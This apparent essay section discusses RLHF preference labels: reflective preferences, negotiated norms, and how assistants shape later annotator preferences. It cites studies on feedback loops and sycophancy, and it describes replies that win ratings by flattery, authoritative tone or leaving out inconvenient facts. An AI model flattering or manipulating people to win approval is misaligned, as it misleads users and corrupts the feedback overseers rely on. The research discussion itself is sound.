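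Coyne also warns against claiming one role for annotators while using another. If a developer says the public decided but keeps whichever of two conflicting answers it likes, it is still following its own judgment while making the annotators look responsible for the result.

### Informed and reflective preferences

When the annotator's own view is supposed to count, a considered answer seems to deserve more weight than a quick one. People usually prefer a reply because of something they believe about it, such as that it is true or will help the user. If that belief is mistaken, following their preference works against their own aim. An annotator who picks a reply without noticing that it recommends a dangerous dose presumably wants the user to be safe, and would switch if they learned of the danger. Reflection can also correct reasoning, as when someone realises that they penalised one reply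 for a fault they overlooked in the other.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how an AI system might aim for what people would want if they knew more or thought harder. They consider this a partial solution because it works for changes in preference that come from learning but doesn't explain how to treat those that come from drift or from deliberately adopting a new way of life.

Reflection may not lead to a single answer. The annotator might first hear from writers who gave up after harsh criticism, then from writers who wasted years because nobody was honest with them. Hearing the same stories in the opposite order might lead to the opposite conclusion, even with the same amount of thought.

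Someone also has to decide which facts people should learn, how long they should reflect and whom they should talk to. Annotators who are given articles about motivation will probably prefer gentler responses than annotators who are given articles about editing. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point, that singling out one set of preferences as the correct one is itself a value judgment. The developer can't settle it by appealing to the person's preferences.

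The reply an annotator would prefer if they knew more may also not suit them as they are now. If they learned a lot of medicine, they might prefer a terse, technical reply that they couldn't have understood before. The natural fix is to ask what the informed person would want for someone without that knowledge, but this is closer to asking an expert for advice than to finding out what the annotator prefers.

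People can dislike the result of satisfying even a carefully chosen preference. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one won't make him happy. If an assistant helps him achieve this ambition, he becomes a poet and dislikes it.

These objections apply most strongly to the idea that every question has one ideal answer. They matter little in the case of the dangerous dose, where almost any reasonable form of reflection would lead to the same choice. A cautious developer could therefore use considered answers only where different conditions produce the same result. Carroll and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI systems, which would let a system act only if every version of the person's preferences rates the outcome at least as highly as doing nothing. They acknowledge that in many situations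 only doing nothing would qualify. In a preference dataset, such a rule would keep the easy comparisons and discard many comparisons about values.

### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences at all. They argue that people build preferences out of values and reasons, such as caring about honesty or not wanting to hurt someone. When a person's preferences change or conflict, we can't tell which to follow from the preferences alone, and some preferences are harmful to other people. They conclude that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people affected.

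They suggest that a general assistant should follow the ideal of a good human assistant. This assistant admits when it is unsure what the user wants and doesn't pretend to know the best option when a choice is truly hard. It may put the user's lasting values ahead of a passing request, but it lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people's interests. With the short story, it would point out the main faults honestly and could let the user choose the tone. Both replies may meet this standard, so the conflicting labels matter less.

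Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think RLHF already works more like this than its usual description suggests. Annotators often judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless, which means applying a standard rather than saying what they personally want. The researchers also accept reward models for narrow tasks in which people readily trade one quality against another, such as planning a trip. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) extends their criticism to direct preference optimisation.

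A defender of preferences could reply that norms have the same problems. People's answers about which norms they want may also shift with the wording of the question or after a discussion. Someone must then apply the norms to particular replies. If the standard is that feedback should be honest without being belittling, an annotator may find a blunt reply belittling one day but not the next. Broad agreement on a rule can hide such inconsistency in how it is applied.

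Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly answer this question by treating people's judgments as information about a standard. A developer can then discount a tired annotator's answer because it is a poor guide to that standard. But a developer who aligns AI to informed preferences can also discount it, because it is a poor guide to what the annotator would want when rested.

The two views differ more clearly when a settled, informed preference conflicts with an agreed norm. A user might want only praise, knowing that it will slow their progress as a writer. An assistant that follows informed preferences would give only praise, while one that follows a norm of honest feedback might add criticism, which the user could fairly call paternalistic. The norm looks more attractive when the preference would harm other people.

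Negotiated norms can also be bad. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that people with harmful values may write those values into the agreement, and proposes an objective minimum standard that no negotiation could lower. People would still have to decide what that standard includes, and they may disagree about it as much as about the norms.

### When the assistant shapes later preferences

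All these approaches become harder to apply once an assistant trained on earlier labels has influenced later ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that checking whether an assistant satisfies people's stated preferences can't distinguish an assistant that respects what they want from one that has changed what they want.

Carroll and colleagues study this problem with a model in which a person's scores for the same event can change, and the AI system's actions can change them. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first Bob rates each exposure at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at +100. If leaving Bob alone scores zero, the value of three exposures depends on whose ratings count:

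| Whose ratings count | Total for three exposures | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Leave him alone |
| Bob at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Show him the theories |
| Bob at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Show him the theories |

Always using the first ratings looks safest here only because Bob started out sceptical. If he had already been a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would keep him one, even if he later regretted it. Collecting new labels from time to time may not help, because by then Bob would ask for more of the same.

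The numbers can't show which Bob is right. The same numbers could describe a teacher introducing Bob to difficult music that he later loves, and then the influence would look welcome. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose ratings count, and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful in some cases. Their examples are simple and invented, so they show that these failures can happen but not how common they are.

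They see standard RLHF as close to the last row of the table, because annotators judge a response after reading it. A response can therefore win by persuading the annotator, for instance by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out inconvenient facts. Training on one reply at a time doesn't remove this incentive, because flattery can work immediately.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested a similar loop with real people. Fifty participants saw each group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether its average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgments, and it classified 65% of new groups as "more sad".

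Another 200 people then did the task under four conditions. In one, participants answered, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. Over time, the answers they gave before seeing the network's also became more biased. They chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time before the interaction and 61.4% in its last block. When participants saw other people's answers instead, their bias didn't grow.

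The network exaggerated the bias because the labels were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels, with 3% of them switched to "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. When they trained it on random labels with the same slight tilt toward "more sad", it classified every group as sad, because always predicting the more common answer is most accurate when the labels are unrelated to the faces.

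Unstable preference labels could have a similar effect. If annotators choose the gentle reply 53% of the time, a reward model should score it only 0.12 higher, which accurately reflects a weak preference. But an assistant trained to get higher scores could answer gently much more than 53% of the time, depending on how tightly the developer limits this training. Users would then see mostly gentle replies, and some of them may later become annotators.

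The experiment is only indirect evidence about preferences, because the question about the faces had a correct answer and participants had reason to think the network might know it. Glickman and Sharot also found that working with an accurate AI system improved people's judgments. In a more closely related 2026 study in *Science*, summarised in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, while increasing their trust in the AI system and their preference for it. A developer who relied on those users' later ratings would reward the sycophancy.

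Carroll and colleagues measure such influence by comparing the change in a person's preferences to the change that would have happened without the system. A developer could approximate this comparison by recruiting annotators who don't use AI assistants, but the rise in daily use among PRISM-X participants suggests that such people are getting harder to find. They may also differ from assistant users in other ways.

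Random assignment would avoid this problem. Half the participants could use a blunt assistant for a few weeks and half a gentle one. Both groups could then judge the same pairs of replies. A difference between the groups would show that the assistants had changed people's preferences. To judge whether the change was legitimate, the developer would still need to know whether participants had learned something about good feedback or had just become used to a tone.
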